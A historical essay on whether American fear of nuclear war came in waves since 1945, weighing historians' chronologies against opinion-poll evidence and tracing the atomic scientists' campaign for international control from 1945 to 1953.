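# Cycles of nuclear fear and apathy in American public life

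## The claim that nuclear fear came in waves

Americans have lived with the possibility of nuclear war since August 1945, but their worry about it has risen and fallen. Historians describe periods of several years when protest, press coverage, films and private anxiety about nuclear weapons increased together, and longer periods when most people seemed to forget the subject. They usually count three waves: one just after Hiroshima, one around the campaign against nuclear testing in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and one around the nuclear freeze movement in the early 1980s. Concern collapsed again as the Cold War ended, and nothing on the scale of the freeze movement has followed.

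Nine countries still have nuclear weapons, though the world total fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,240 in 2025, according to the advocacy group Citizens for Global Solutions (2026). American policy changed less than the public mood did. In *Peace Protest and Policy* (1993), David Meyer, who studies social movements, called it a riddle that protest had varied enormously while policy stayed fairly stable for four decades.

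### The nuclear age in outline

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing well over 100,000 people. No other country had the weapon until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. Both countries then developed hydrogen bombs, up to a thousand times as powerful, and intercontinental missiles that could carry them from one country to the other in about half an hour.

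Nuclear testing was itself dangerous because explosions throw up radioactive particles that come down later, sometimes thousands of miles away. By 1959, this fallout was turning up in American wheat and milk. The government promoted civil defense, meaning shelters, sirens, school drills and evacuation plans to protect civilians in an attack. Confrontations over Berlin in 1961 and over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962 made an attack seem imminent.

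In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but let them continue underground. Other arms control agreements followed, including the 1972 SALT I accords, which capped missile launchers but did not reduce the destructive power of the warheads. By then American officials publicly based their strategy mainly on deterrence, which meant preventing an attack by threatening to destroy the attacker in retaliation.

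Relations worsened again in the late 1970s, and Ronald Reagan took office in 1981 committed to a large nuclear buildup. His opponents rallied behind the nuclear freeze, a proposal that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985. Two years later he and Reagan agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles in Europe, and in 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved.

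### Four authors and what each of them counted

*From Activism to Apathy*, by the historian Paul Boyer (1984), is the best-known statement of the wave claim. Boyer was responding to the retired diplomat George Kennan, who in 1981 had compared the way Americans had piled up nuclear weapons to lemmings heading for the sea. Boyer wrote that public engagement had gone through "several distinct cycles of activism and apparent passivity", and that Kennan's comparison suited the passive years from 1963 to the late 1970s but not the whole period.

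Boyer followed several kinds of evidence. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons jumped in 1954 and dropped steeply after 1963. Science-fiction stories about nuclear war multiplied from the mid-1950s and then became less common. The Student Peace Union's national conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, but only twenty-five came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. None of these would be strong evidence alone, but together they strengthen his case because they declined at about the same time.

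Boyer also took part in the freeze campaign. In *Fallout* (1998), a later collection of essays, he recalls that by 1982 it had drawn him into a hectic round of speeches and local strategy meetings. He wrote the 1984 article near the peak of the next wave of fear, when any earlier lull was likely to look deep. *Fallout* keeps the three rounds of fear but describes a milder decline between the second and third, when engagement "somewhat diminished—but by no means disappeared".

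In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Lawrence Wittner (2013) counts three great upsurges of protest rather than fear, each larger than the one before. His count covers the whole world, from Britain's Aldermaston marches to the independent peace groups of East Germany. His dates may not fit the United States, because a worldwide count can hide a quiet period in one country. Wittner also insists that disarmament remained a public concern between the upsurges.

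Meyer counts four American movements. In *Protest Cycles and Political Process* (1993), he observes that small groups have protested against nuclear policy every year since 1945, but that their concern has only occasionally spread to a wide public. He lists those occasions in *How to Save the World* (2025): the atomic scientists' campaign of the 1940s, the movement to ban the bomb, the campaign against antiballistic missiles (weapons for shooting down incoming missiles), and the freeze. He explains their timing mainly by changes in policy and politics outside the movements. For at least part of this work, he used mass media sources to date the periods of mobilization, so a protest that reporters ignored would hardly register, and press attention cannot be used as an independent check on his dates.

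Spencer Weart, a physicist turned historian, studied nuclear imagery instead. Crease's *Nuclear fear revisited* describes his finding that stories of nuclear disaster have the same plot as much older tales in which a magician or alchemist pries into nature's secrets and releases a power he cannot control. Weart argues that these images are old and nearly permanent, and that events bring them back to public attention. He also studied the fear of nuclear reactors, which he regards as partly a displaced fear of war.

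The table sets out a rough chronology of the American waves. The boundaries are approximate.

| Years | Phase | Main events | Where the authors differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 to about 1949 | First wave | Hiroshima; the atomic scientists' campaign; calls for world government | Weart places the great rise in fear later, in 1954 |
| About 1949 to 1954 | Lull in protest | Soviet bomb; Korean War; first hydrogen bombs | Boyer remembers renewed fear in these years |
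| 1954 to 1963 | Second wave | Fallout; test-ban campaign; Berlin and Cuba | Wittner starts the upsurge in the late 1950s |
| 1963 to the late 1970s | Lull | Test ban; Vietnam War; SALT I | Wittner dates the decline of protest from the mid-1960s; Meyer counts a separate movement against antiballistic missiles |
| Late 1970s to the mid-1980s | Third wave | Reagan's buildup; the freeze | Wittner extends it through the 1980s |
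| Since the late 1980s | Lull with short rises | Arms reductions; end of the Soviet Union | Weart dates the decline from 1986, Wittner the sharp decline from the 1990s |

Some of these differences are only about where to divide a gradual change into periods. Others come from counting different things. Hiroshima set off an immediate burst of apocalyptic writing, and Boyer holds that nearly every later nuclear theme had appeared by 1950. According to Michael Gordin's (2012) review of *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, Weart holds that fear escalated dramatically only with the American hydrogen-bomb test of 1954, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Boyer and Weart can both be right, since the themes may have been in print by 1950 but reached their full emotional force only when fallout began to land on people far from any battlefield.

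The antiballistic missile dispute is a harder case, because Meyer counts it as one of his four movements while Boyer treats it as a minor incident in a long lull. Boyer says the debate was confined mostly to strategists, a few columnists and a small group of arms-control specialists. As evidence of the public's indifference, he quotes the MIT provost Jerome Wiesner, who was writing in 1967, two years before the Senate narrowly approved the system. But Boyer's footnotes list reports of rallies and grassroots action in 1969. Meyer seems to be right, at least about activism, although a campaign against one weapon system need not mean that the wider public had begun to fear war again.

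On the end of the third wave, Boyer wrote in 1989 that nuclear issues had vanished from the national consciousness. Wittner concedes only that protest "waned somewhat" in the late 1980s. According to Crease, Weart singles out two events of 1986: the Reykjavik summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, which eased the fear of war, and the Chernobyl reactor disaster, which in the long run made the dispute over nuclear power less intense. Because Chernobyl was a reactor accident, Weart's date is not strictly a date for the end of the fear of war.

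### Five things that can move separately

Much of this disagreement dissolves once "nuclear fear" gives way to narrower terms. At least five different things can rise and fall:

- Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted. Pollsters usually measure it with open questions, above all Gallup's question asking what is the most important problem facing the country.
- Expectation of war is the share of people who say that a world war or nuclear war is likely within a stated time.
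- Worry is how often or how strongly people say the prospect troubles them.
- Activism is organized effort to change nuclear policy, which one can count in groups, members, marches and votes.
- Cultural output is the supply of films, novels, songs, broadcasts and articles on the subject.

A wave is a period of several years in which attention, protest and cultural output rise together and then fall. The three do not always move together. Wittner writes that the first surge of protest faded as the Cold War intensified, and Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, says that fear of the Soviet Union grew greater than fear of nuclear war. But Boyer, who was a schoolboy in Ohio in 1945, remembers nervous talk of atomic confrontation after the Soviet test of 1949 and the outbreak of war in Korea. If his memory is representative, worry rose while activism fell. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nuclear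 Weapons and War, Popular Images of*, cultural attention to the bomb also diminished in those years.

The 1980s are better documented. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, drew 100 million viewers in November 1983. Powell notes in a University of Chicago master's thesis that Americans' predictions of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already declining when the film aired. Using the film's audience to date the peak would therefore place it a year too late.

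Historians use "apathy" to mean low salience and low activism while the danger persists. People can be apathetic in this sense and still believe war is possible. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast on November 9, 1965, two years into the supposed lull, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. Boyer, who tells this story, also grants that the fading of fear after 1963 had "a certain rational basis", because the chance that anyone would use the arsenals had probably fallen, even though they were growing. "Apathy" implies blame that the facts may not always justify. The sections that follow therefore keep the five measures apart and use the word only in the narrow sense above.

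### The case that the unease never receded

Margot Henriksen, a historian at the University of Hawaii, rejects the idea of a quiet 1960s. Her *Dr. Strangelove's America* (1997) covers the period from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos to the early 1970s, including about half of Boyer's long lull. According to her publisher, the University of California Press, she argues that Cold War rhetoric drowned out the scientists' protests and encouraged a "culture of consensus", against which a "culture of dissent" grew up in film noir, science fiction, Beat poetry, rock and roll, Pop Art and black humor. In this reading, the response to the bomb reached its climax in the upheavals of the 1960s. Henriksen concludes that the decade's new values "limited the potential of America's system of atomic arrogance", as quoted in a review from the Independent Institute.

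According to the description of *Dr. Strangelove's America* reproduced by the bookseller Alibri, observers had mistaken the national mood for acceptance or indifference because there was little organized, extensive protest against nuclear weapons until the 1980s. That premise is hard to reconcile with Boyer's account of 1961, when Women Strike for Peace brought out fifty thousand women in sixty cities. The argument could still hold without it, because people may express an anxiety in ways that never mention its cause.

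It is hard to judge from popular culture whether nuclear fear ever subsided. Henriksen's examples include Elvis Presley's "All Shook Up" and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. *I Fear Ike*, a hostile review in the Washington Examiner, objects to her treating the replacement of television's wholesome Cleavers and Nelsons by the Addams Family and the Munsters as a sign of atomic-age unease. If a comedy about friendly monsters counts as evidence of nuclear fear, similar evidence can be found in any decade, so this method could not detect a lull even if there had been one.

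Boyer reads *The Blob* and *Attack of the Crab Monsters* as products of the 1950s fallout scare, so he is poorly placed to reject *The Munsters* as evidence of fear in the 1960s. But his chronology does not depend on monsters. Both the articles that named nuclear weapons and the organizations that campaigned against them declined, and this evidence requires much less interpretation. Henriksen's evidence cannot overturn that, but it leaves open whether worry also declined.

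Weart's version of this suspicion is easier to test. In *Questions and answers with Spencer Weart* (Matthews, 2012), he said that fears of nuclear energy "went underground" after the late 1980s while the underlying perceptions hardly changed, and he pointed to the panicky reaction to the 2011 Fukushima reactor accident. If he is right, the fear should return quickly when something triggers it, and people should report it when asked directly in surveys, even if they don't bring it up themselves.

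### Too few waves to make a cycle

It is now generally accepted that nuclear anxiety has risen and fallen since 1945, and James Wertsch starts from this view in *Nuclear fear and anxiety* (2025). "Cycle" is a stronger word, since it suggests that each phase leads to the next or that the phases recur at regular intervals. Three waves are very little evidence for either. They peaked around 1946, around 1960 and in 1982, at unequal intervals, and no wave of the same size has followed in more than forty years.

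The number of waves depends on how strong public fear must be to count as one. Including the antiballistic missile campaign gives four waves, with quite different spacing. The second wave could also be split into a fallout scare that began in 1954 and a war scare over Berlin and Cuba in 1961 and 1962, since people can fear strontium in milk without expecting an attack. Scientific American's review of *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* places the peak of the fear in the week of the Cuban missile crisis.

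Meyer's titles did much to attach the word "cycle" to nuclear protest, but he criticizes explanations that rest on fatigue or on inevitable cycles of engagement. He describes a recurring sequence in which officials depart from established policy, protest grows, the officials moderate their words or plans, and protest becomes harder to sustain. This sequence could happen three times in forty years or not at all, depending on what governments do. "Wave" is a safer word than "cycle" because it doesn't imply that another will follow. There have been too few waves for their number to prove much about causes. Better evidence comes from checking, within each wave, whether protest, worry and expectation changed before or after the events that supposedly drove them.

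## What opinion polls show about the waves

Opinion polls are a check on the historians' chronology because pollsters sampled all adults, not just the people who marched or wrote. The polls cover three of the five measures: expectation of war, salience and worry. But no pollster asked the same nuclear question in the same words throughout the years 1945 to 1988, and a change of wording could alter the results a great deal.

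Early polls about protection from the bomb show how much a question's wording can affect the answers. Two months after the Second World War ended, 53% of Americans told Gallup that the country could develop a way to protect itself, according to Lyons, in *Facing Fear in America*. In December 1945 the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), an academic polling organization, told people that General Arnold and many scientists saw no real defense against a surprise attack, then asked whether there was one. Only 11% said yes. Six months later, in a survey that mentioned no experts, 54% thought the United States would work out an effective defense in time. Graham (1986), in *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense*, collected both of these later questions and warns that answers on the subject are extremely sensitive to wording. The low figure in December probably resulted from the appeal to experts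 and from asking about an existing defense rather than a future one, not from Americans losing their faith in defense and recovering it within eight months.

### Expectation of war did not follow the waves

Between 1950 and 1965, Gallup repeatedly asked whether Americans thought the country was "likely to get into another world war in the next 5 years". Smith compiled the results for the article "Nuclear Anxiety" (1988) and included them in *The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (2003). The table shows six of the 21 readings alongside the usual chronology of protest.

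| Date of poll | Expected a world war within five years | State of protest |
|---|---|---|
| March 1951 | 76% | Lull |
| December 1954 | 50% | Start of the second wave |
| August 1959 | 19% | Second wave |
| September 1961 | 53% | Second wave |
| April 1963 | 24% | End of the second wave |
| June 1965 | 34% | Lull |

Only the September 1961 poll, taken during the Berlin crisis, roughly fits the wave account. The share of respondents who expected war was highest during the Korean War, after the first wave of protest had collapsed, which supports Boyer's memory, from his school days, of nervous talk in those years. It then fell by more than half between 1954 and 1959, while fallout was becoming a national scandal and the test-ban campaign was organizing. It had also dropped to 24% some months before the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the treaty cannot explain that drop.

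The wording of the question varied until November 1957, then stayed the same. Most readings up to 1954 came from a two-part question, which asked first about a world war in the coming year and then about one in the next five years. In April 1957 Gallup began by saying that everybody hoped there would be no such war, then asked for a best guess. These changes might account for a few percentage points, but hardly for a fall from 76% to 19%.

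Even when the wording stayed the same, the answers could change within weeks. The share expecting war rose from 34% in May 1960 to 47% in July, after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and fell back to 32% the following March. In October 1959, 37% had no opinion. Many people seem to have been reacting to the news, and few can have had a settled forecast.

The increase after 1963 matters most for the claim that nuclear concern vanished. Gallup used the same wording in April 1963 and June 1965 and interviewed more than 3,000 people each time, so sampling error could not plausibly explain a ten-point rise. The share expecting war within a year also rose, but this is weaker evidence. That share fell from 26% in July 1951 to 11% in the first days of 1955, and was 5% in April 1963 and 21% in March 1966. In 1963, however, Gallup asked this question only of people who had already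 said war was likely within five years, which probably lowered the result and made the later rise look larger than it was.

In the Gallup figures, expectation of war reached a low point in the spring of 1963 and then rose again. If fear means expectation of war, it did not decline steadily in the first years of the lull, although the journalist Peter Ognibene, whom Boyer quotes, wrote in 1976 that the fear of nuclear war had "steadily receded".

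One objection is that Gallup asked about a world war, not a nuclear war. The people answering may have seen little difference. A review of the polls by Kramer, Kalick and Milburn (1983) found that since 1946 between 63% and 79% of Americans had believed that any major war would be nuclear. But the escalation in Vietnam could have made a wider war seem more likely without making people think more about the bomb. In December 1965, 82% of Americans told Gallup they expected the coming year to be troubled, with much international discord, up from 57% in January.

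Surveys that named nuclear war directly show no comparable rise. The sociologist Jiri Nehnevajsa ran a series of civil defense surveys in which people judged how likely such a war was. He converted the answers to an index that runs from 0, if everyone thinks nuclear war impossible or very unlikely, to 1, if everyone thinks it certain or very likely. Nehnevajsa (1987), in *Some Issues in Emergency Management*, reports six values:

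- 1963: .456
- 1964: .423
- 1966: .432
- 1972: .415
- 1978: .469
- 1987: .468

On this evidence, Americans thought nuclear war slightly less likely in 1966 than in 1963, although more of them expected a world war. Neither result shows a collapse in expectations of war, and the two are compatible if people were thinking of Vietnam when they answered Gallup.

Nehnevajsa's index is less reliable than its three decimal places suggest. People answered on a scale from 0 to 10 in the first three surveys, but chose among verbal answers such as "likely" and "50-50" in the later ones. A bigger limitation is that the index includes no surveys from before 1963 or between 1978 and 1987, so it misses both the Berlin crisis and the height of the freeze movement. Nehnevajsa describes the figures as remarkably stable, but they would look stable anyway without readings at the probable peaks.

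The best figures for the early 1980s come from questions about a longer period. In April 1982, 48% of Americans thought a nuclear war involving the country was likely within ten years, and 45% thought it unlikely, according to Moore in *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion*. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* reports that at the end of 1983, 52% put the chance of a world war within ten years at even or higher. These figures may reflect less alarm than the 53% of September 1961, because people have more reason to expect a war within ten years than within five.

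### The fall from 64% to 16%

Boyer's main statistic for the lull is the share of Americans who listed "War (especially nuclear war)" as the nation's most urgent problem. He writes that it fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by 1965, and that the subject disappeared from the list soon afterwards. His footnote cites *Hopes and Fears of the American People*, a 1971 book by Albert Cantril and Charles Roll, and a page of the collected Gallup polls.

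The two sources probably used different questions. Cantril's surveys were about hopes and fears. *Study Cantril (1965)*, in the World Database of Happiness, describes a 1959 American survey in which 1,549 adults imagined a ladder with their greatest hopes for the country at the top and their worst fears at the bottom. The database also records that interviewers in Cantril's international surveys of about 1960 asked an open question about people's fears and worries for their country's future. Gallup's most-important-problem question was about the present. Someone could easily name nuclear war as the worst thing that might happen to the United States and still think unemployment was more urgent.

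Other Gallup results make it unlikely that the 64% came from the most-important-problem question. In nine polls between June and October 1960, all foreign subjects together made up 46% to 60% of the answers. War alone probably did not reach 64% the year before, when fewer people expected a war than at any other time in the 1950s. Even in November 1962, just after the Cuban crisis, only 21% of the answers referred in general terms to the threat of war, the Cold War or atomic war, though another 31% named Cuba. If Boyer's 16% for 1965 came from the most-important-problem question, the true decline may have been modest.

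The 64% is also hard to read as a sign that people expected war. When Gallup asked about the next five years, 23% expected a war in May 1959, 19% in August and 31% in October. So at least half of those who named war in that year's survey probably did not expect one within five years. The results are compatible because a question about fears invites people to mention whatever would be most terrible, however improbable, while a question about problems also makes them consider what is pressing. Mueller (1996), in *Fifteen Propositions About American Foreign Policy and Public Opinion*, observes that people reasonably factor probability into their answers to Gallup's question about problems. He points out that nobody has ever named the explosion of the sun, although it would do even more damage than a nuclear war.

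Boyer may still be right that salience fell. On Gallup's own question, foreign affairs fell to between 20% and 41% of the answers in 1964, a change Mueller dates to the improvement in Soviet-American relations around the test ban. But the range rose to between 37% and 57% in 1965, not far below that of 1960, and by 1966 Vietnam far outstripped every other foreign concern. Concern about nuclear war probably declined for longer, but Boyer's two figures cannot show by how much, because they come from different questions.

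### Why few people named nuclear war

Nuclear war could have killed most of the population, yet people seldom named it when polls asked for the country's most important problem. Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick (1986) studied this experimentally in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions*. The form of the question partly explains it. Mueller calls it "something of a contest", in which people must choose among all the calamities in the news and are given little encouragement to name more than one. Vietnam, race riots or inflation could therefore push nuclear war off the list even if people thought it was as dangerous as before.

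The results differed again when people chose from a list. In January 1963 NORC handed people a card with eight issues and asked which was the most important. Communism in the United States came first with 31%, and the danger of a world war second with 24%. Juvenile delinquency and education followed with 16% each. Because the card reminded people of the danger of war, this result is weak evidence of how readily they would have thought of it on their own.

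Mueller also thinks the most-important-problem question exaggerates how much people care about public affairs of any kind. He estimates that the number of people naming a problem would probably fall by half if pollsters first asked whether they had given the country's problems any attention. His best evidence is a survey by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer, whose interviewers asked what kinds of things people worried about most. Four in five mentioned only personal and family problems. When the interviewers asked specifically about political or world problems, 52% had nothing to add.

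Stouffer's group interviewed 6,500 Americans in the summer of 1954, and only 8% said that they worried most about war and other world problems, according to The Harvard Crimson. That July, 59% told Gallup that there was much danger of a world war. Expecting a war was therefore not a reliable sign of worrying about one. Both surveys took place in the months after the hydrogen-bomb test that Weart regards as the start of the great rise in nuclear fear.

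Far more people reported nuclear fear when pollsters mentioned it. In about 1961 Gallup asked whether fears of nuclear war or fallout had affected people's outlook or their plans for the future. Lyons reports that 30% described a general dread, 11% said it was hard to plan ahead, and 10% were pessimistic and unsure whether they would wake up alive each day. Gallup worded the question as if people had such fears, so some probably reported fears that were not often on their minds. But it is hard to believe that a tenth of the public made up their doubts about waking up alive.

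Mueller also reports that in 1986 and 1987, after the freeze movement had peaked, more than a fifth of Americans still named fear of war as the country's greatest problem. This does not fit the usual date for the end of the third wave. Public concern seems to have outlasted activism by some years, which suggests that it did not simply follow news coverage of the protests.

### Beliefs that changed little in forty years

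The psychologist Susan Fiske makes the most thorough case against dramatic waves. Her *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies made since 1945, mainly surveys of adults, with some questionnaires and experiments on college students. Fiske wanted to describe the typical adult, and found that beliefs about nuclear war had changed very little and differed surprisingly little by age, sex, race, education, income or political ideology.

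In her account, the typical American thinks a nuclear war is fairly unlikely in the next ten years, but far from impossible. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of one within their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago at one in two. People surveyed in 1954 and 1982 described nuclear war in similar ways. They talked more about ruined cities and barren land than about dead and injured people, and their descriptions contained about twice as much abstract material as concrete detail. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human suffering.

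Fiske found only one large change in these beliefs. In the 1950s about 40% rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor; by 1983 about 70% did. A Gallup poll taken some months after the Cuban crisis put the figure at 52%. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military could protect the country completely or at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s people no longer believed this. They had presumably noticed that the weapons had become much more destructive, though they took decades to conclude that they would not survive a nuclear war.

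Fiske combined people's estimates of the likelihood of war with their estimates of their own survival, and calculated that they gave themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. Despite these odds, most people rarely thought about nuclear war. They reported fear, terror and sadness when asked to imagine it, but the typical adult seldom worried about it otherwise.

Most adults did not write to their representatives, join an organization, give money or sign petitions, even while a large majority supported a nuclear freeze. Fiske finds this unsurprising because most people take little part in politics beyond voting, whatever the issue, and there was no evidence that they expected their actions on this one to make a difference. Their inaction therefore does not show that they were unafraid.

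Fiske's conclusion about stability needs some qualification. She relies heavily on comparisons between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, two tense periods when about half the public thought war likely in some sense. This comparison misses the fall to 19% in 1959. She also notes that researchers conducted more surveys when public interest was high, as after the first Soviet bomb or the Cuban crisis. Gallup's five-year series is similarly uneven, with eleven readings between April 1957 and September 1961 and only two in the next four years. There is therefore the least evidence for the lulls, the periods most important for testing the argument about apathy.

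Opinion of the bomb itself also changed slowly, without an obvious wave. Moore reports the results of a Gallup question on whether developing the bomb had been a good or a bad thing. Just after Japan's surrender, 69% said good and 17% said bad. In 1947 the figures were 55% and 38%, and in 1949, after the Soviet test, they were 59% and 29%. Americans seem to have become a little more favorable to the bomb once an adversary had it, perhaps because it now seemed more necessary. When Gallup next asked, in 1990, a majority said bad. Opinion could have risen and fallen many times in those 41 years, but the results suggest a long decline in approval that continued both during protest movements and between them.

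### How stable beliefs fit with shifting attention

People's beliefs about nuclear war can stay stable while their attention to it changes greatly. A person can believe for forty years that a nuclear war would be the end of everything, but think about it mainly when there is a crisis in Berlin or a president talks loosely about fighting one. In *The Politics of Failure*, Graham (1989) examined more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988 and found that public attitudes to arms control were relatively stable, while public attention came in short, uneven bursts.

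Expectation of war is harder to interpret, because Fiske's studies suggest that it was fairly steady, while Gallup's series shows that it varied. Part of the difference comes from the time span people had in mind. A one-in-three chance of war, spread evenly over forty years, is about 1% a year and 5% in five years. Someone who believed this would normally say no to Gallup's question about the next five years. During a confrontation the same person might say yes, then no again once it ended, without much change in their view of the long-term danger.

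Yes-or-no questions also exaggerate small changes. If many people think the chance of war is just below even, a slight increase in their estimates will move them all from "unlikely" to "likely". Changing the answer choices can also shift the results. In Nehnevajsa's surveys, the share who called nuclear war likely or very likely rose from 28.7% in 1978 to 39.1% in 1987, but the share who called it unlikely or very unlikely rose too, from 36.8% to 53.6%, and the average hardly moved. He had stopped showing people a card with a "50-50" answer and instead asked by telephone whether war was likely or unlikely, so people who would have chosen the middle had to pick one or the other.

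Neither point can explain a fall from 76% to 19% in eight years. Americans must have thought a world war much less likely in 1959 than in 1951. Fiske's claim of stability therefore holds for what people thought a nuclear war would be like, and perhaps for how likely they thought one was in their lifetimes, but not for whether they thought war was close. Graham also allows for such shifts, arguing that the general public forms and changes its attitudes in response to real events.

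Henriksen and Weart both suspect that worry survived the lulls, but the polls do not clearly show whether it did. No pollster seems to have repeated a good question about worry at regular intervals from the 1950s to the 1980s. People did report fear when interviewers raised the subject, as Weart's theory of buried fear predicts, but they would also have done so if they had merely been answering politely about something plainly frightening.

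The polls are also a poor test of whether activism came in waves. Fiske describes the typical adult, who could have done nothing whether the protest movement was tiny or very big. One percent of American adults in 1960 was about a million people, which would have been an enormous movement but only about fifteen people in a Gallup sample of 1,500. Graham distinguishes the general public from an opinion and policy elite of less than a tenth of the population, whose views change relatively quickly with press coverage, government policy and intellectual fashion. He found that government leaders usually mistook this group's opinions for the public's. Historians who work from magazine articles and the records of peace groups risk making the same mistake, because the elite produced most of that evidence.

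## Scientists' warnings and the first alarm, 1945 to 1953

The atomic bomb frightened Americans before anyone organized a campaign about it. The day after Hiroshima, the St. Louis Post-Dispatch warned that science might have "deeded an earth in ruins to the ants". A day later, the Milwaukee Journal printed a map of Milwaukee with circles showing how much of the city the bomb would destroy. Boyer collects these reactions in *Fallout*. By November, *Life* magazine was picturing missiles carrying atomic bombs across the oceans, although Robey notes in *The Atomic American* (2017) that such missiles were more than a decade away.

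Some of the scientists who had built the bomb wanted to use this fear. They thought the public would demand international control of atomic energy if it stayed frightened, and that only such control could prevent an arms race. The first wave is therefore a test of whether experts can stir up public fear and steer it toward a particular policy.

### Frightening people for a purpose

In 1944, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his worries about a postwar arms race to Churchill and Roosevelt, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Secrecy kept such warnings from the public until Hiroshima. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the bomb, then formed local groups such as the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, and a national Federation of American Scientists. Researchers in Chicago also launched the *Bulletin of the Atomic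 Scientists*, best known for the clock on its cover, set just short of midnight. According to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004), the movement sought civilian control of atomic research at home and some form of international control.

The scientists' public appeals relied heavily on fear. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, opened an article in *Collier's* with the words "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio program described an imaginary atomic attack on the city, after which troops sealed off the ruins and let nobody return. A 1947 *Reader's Digest* article described an imaginary radioactive mist over New York that left 389,101 people dead or missing, including looters shot by the National Guard. Boyer, who describes all three, shows that the scientists used fear deliberately. The office manager of the Chicago group advised one speaker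 to "scare them a little" and add some scientific background. But the scientists believed their warnings, and usually ended them with an appeal for international control.

The Federation's best-known publication was *One World or None* (1946), a cheap paperback of essays by prominent Americans. In his essay, Albert Einstein argued that the only way out was a supranational organization able to make war impossible. The book sold more than 100,000 copies, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*. That November, Einstein and his colleagues on the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists appealed for $1 million for a national education campaign. They lectured, published leaflets, spoke on the radio and supported some of the first documentaries about nuclear weapons (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). Some of this material reached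 largely apolitical people. Boyer found one of the committee's pamphlets among the papers of his father, a businessman, who had underlined parts of it.

John Hersey, a reporter who was not part of the scientists' campaign, told the stories of six survivors in flat, factual prose in *Hiroshima*, which filled an entire issue of the *New Yorker* in August 1946. Boyer credits him with turning the "Japs" of wartime propaganda back into human beings, but thinks that for many readers the book closed a troubling episode rather than prompting them to act. One reader wrote to the magazine, "It was marvelous. Now let us drop a handful on Moscow." One letter is weak evidence of how readers in general responded, but it shows that a person could understand what the bomb did and still want to use it.

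The scientists used Hiroshima mainly to show what could happen to American cities. One campaigner for international control even urged the pacifist A. J. Muste to tone down his criticism of the bombing of Japan because it distracted people from the political task.

### A remedy that needed Soviet consent

In January 1946 Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control. The committee asked a group of consultants for a proposal, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted most of what became the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants rejected a simple treaty banning the bomb. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes them as seeing "no prospect for security" in an agreement that relied only on inspection and similar police methods. They wanted an international authority to run the dangerous activities and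 leave the safe ones to individual countries. Oppenheimer hoped to make this division workable by "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant adding another isotope so that nobody could use the fuel in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe note that this hope proved misguided.

Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a modified version in June and insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the weapons, destroy their stocks within three months of ratifying the treaty, and keep the Security Council veto. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have had to disarm before knowing whether enforcement would work.

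The commission approved Baruch's plan on December 30, 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune's report, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, called it "a historic agreement". But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, which never adopted it, as Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains. The Americans, who were rapidly demobilizing their conventional forces and saw Soviet troops as a threat to eastern Europe, refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

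Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, since the two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By their account, the American administration had lost any hope it had by the middle of 1946. Frightening the American public more would probably not have saved the plan, because American voters had no influence over Stalin. Zaidi and Dafoe report that domestic pressure did sway Truman, forcing him to commit the country to the principle of international control in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything from Moscow in exchange.

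### Half the public was not worried

The best evidence of how the campaign affected ordinary people is a national survey made in June and August 1946, around the time of the American bomb tests at Bikini atoll. Eberhart (1947) reported in the *Bulletin* that about 98% of adults had heard of the bomb and hardly any of them doubted its power. Yet half said they were not at all worried about it, and only a quarter admitted to being worried.

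Only about one in seven of the people who weren't worried gave a reason to think the bomb was no threat, such as the American monopoly or the prospect of a defense. Most said that there was no use worrying about something they couldn't help, that they were too busy, or that the problem belonged to the government or the scientists. One person knew the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it". People like this either lacked a sense of efficacy, the belief that they or their government can do something to reduce the danger, or had it only as trust in officials. The scientists' warnings gave them more reasons to think the bomb was terrible, which they already believed.

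The survey cannot show whether the campaign raised worry, because nobody had asked the same question in 1945. The campaign may have slowed a decline in worry after the first shock. But only a quarter of adults said they were worried, which suggests that a year of articles, broadcasts and lectures had not terrified the country.

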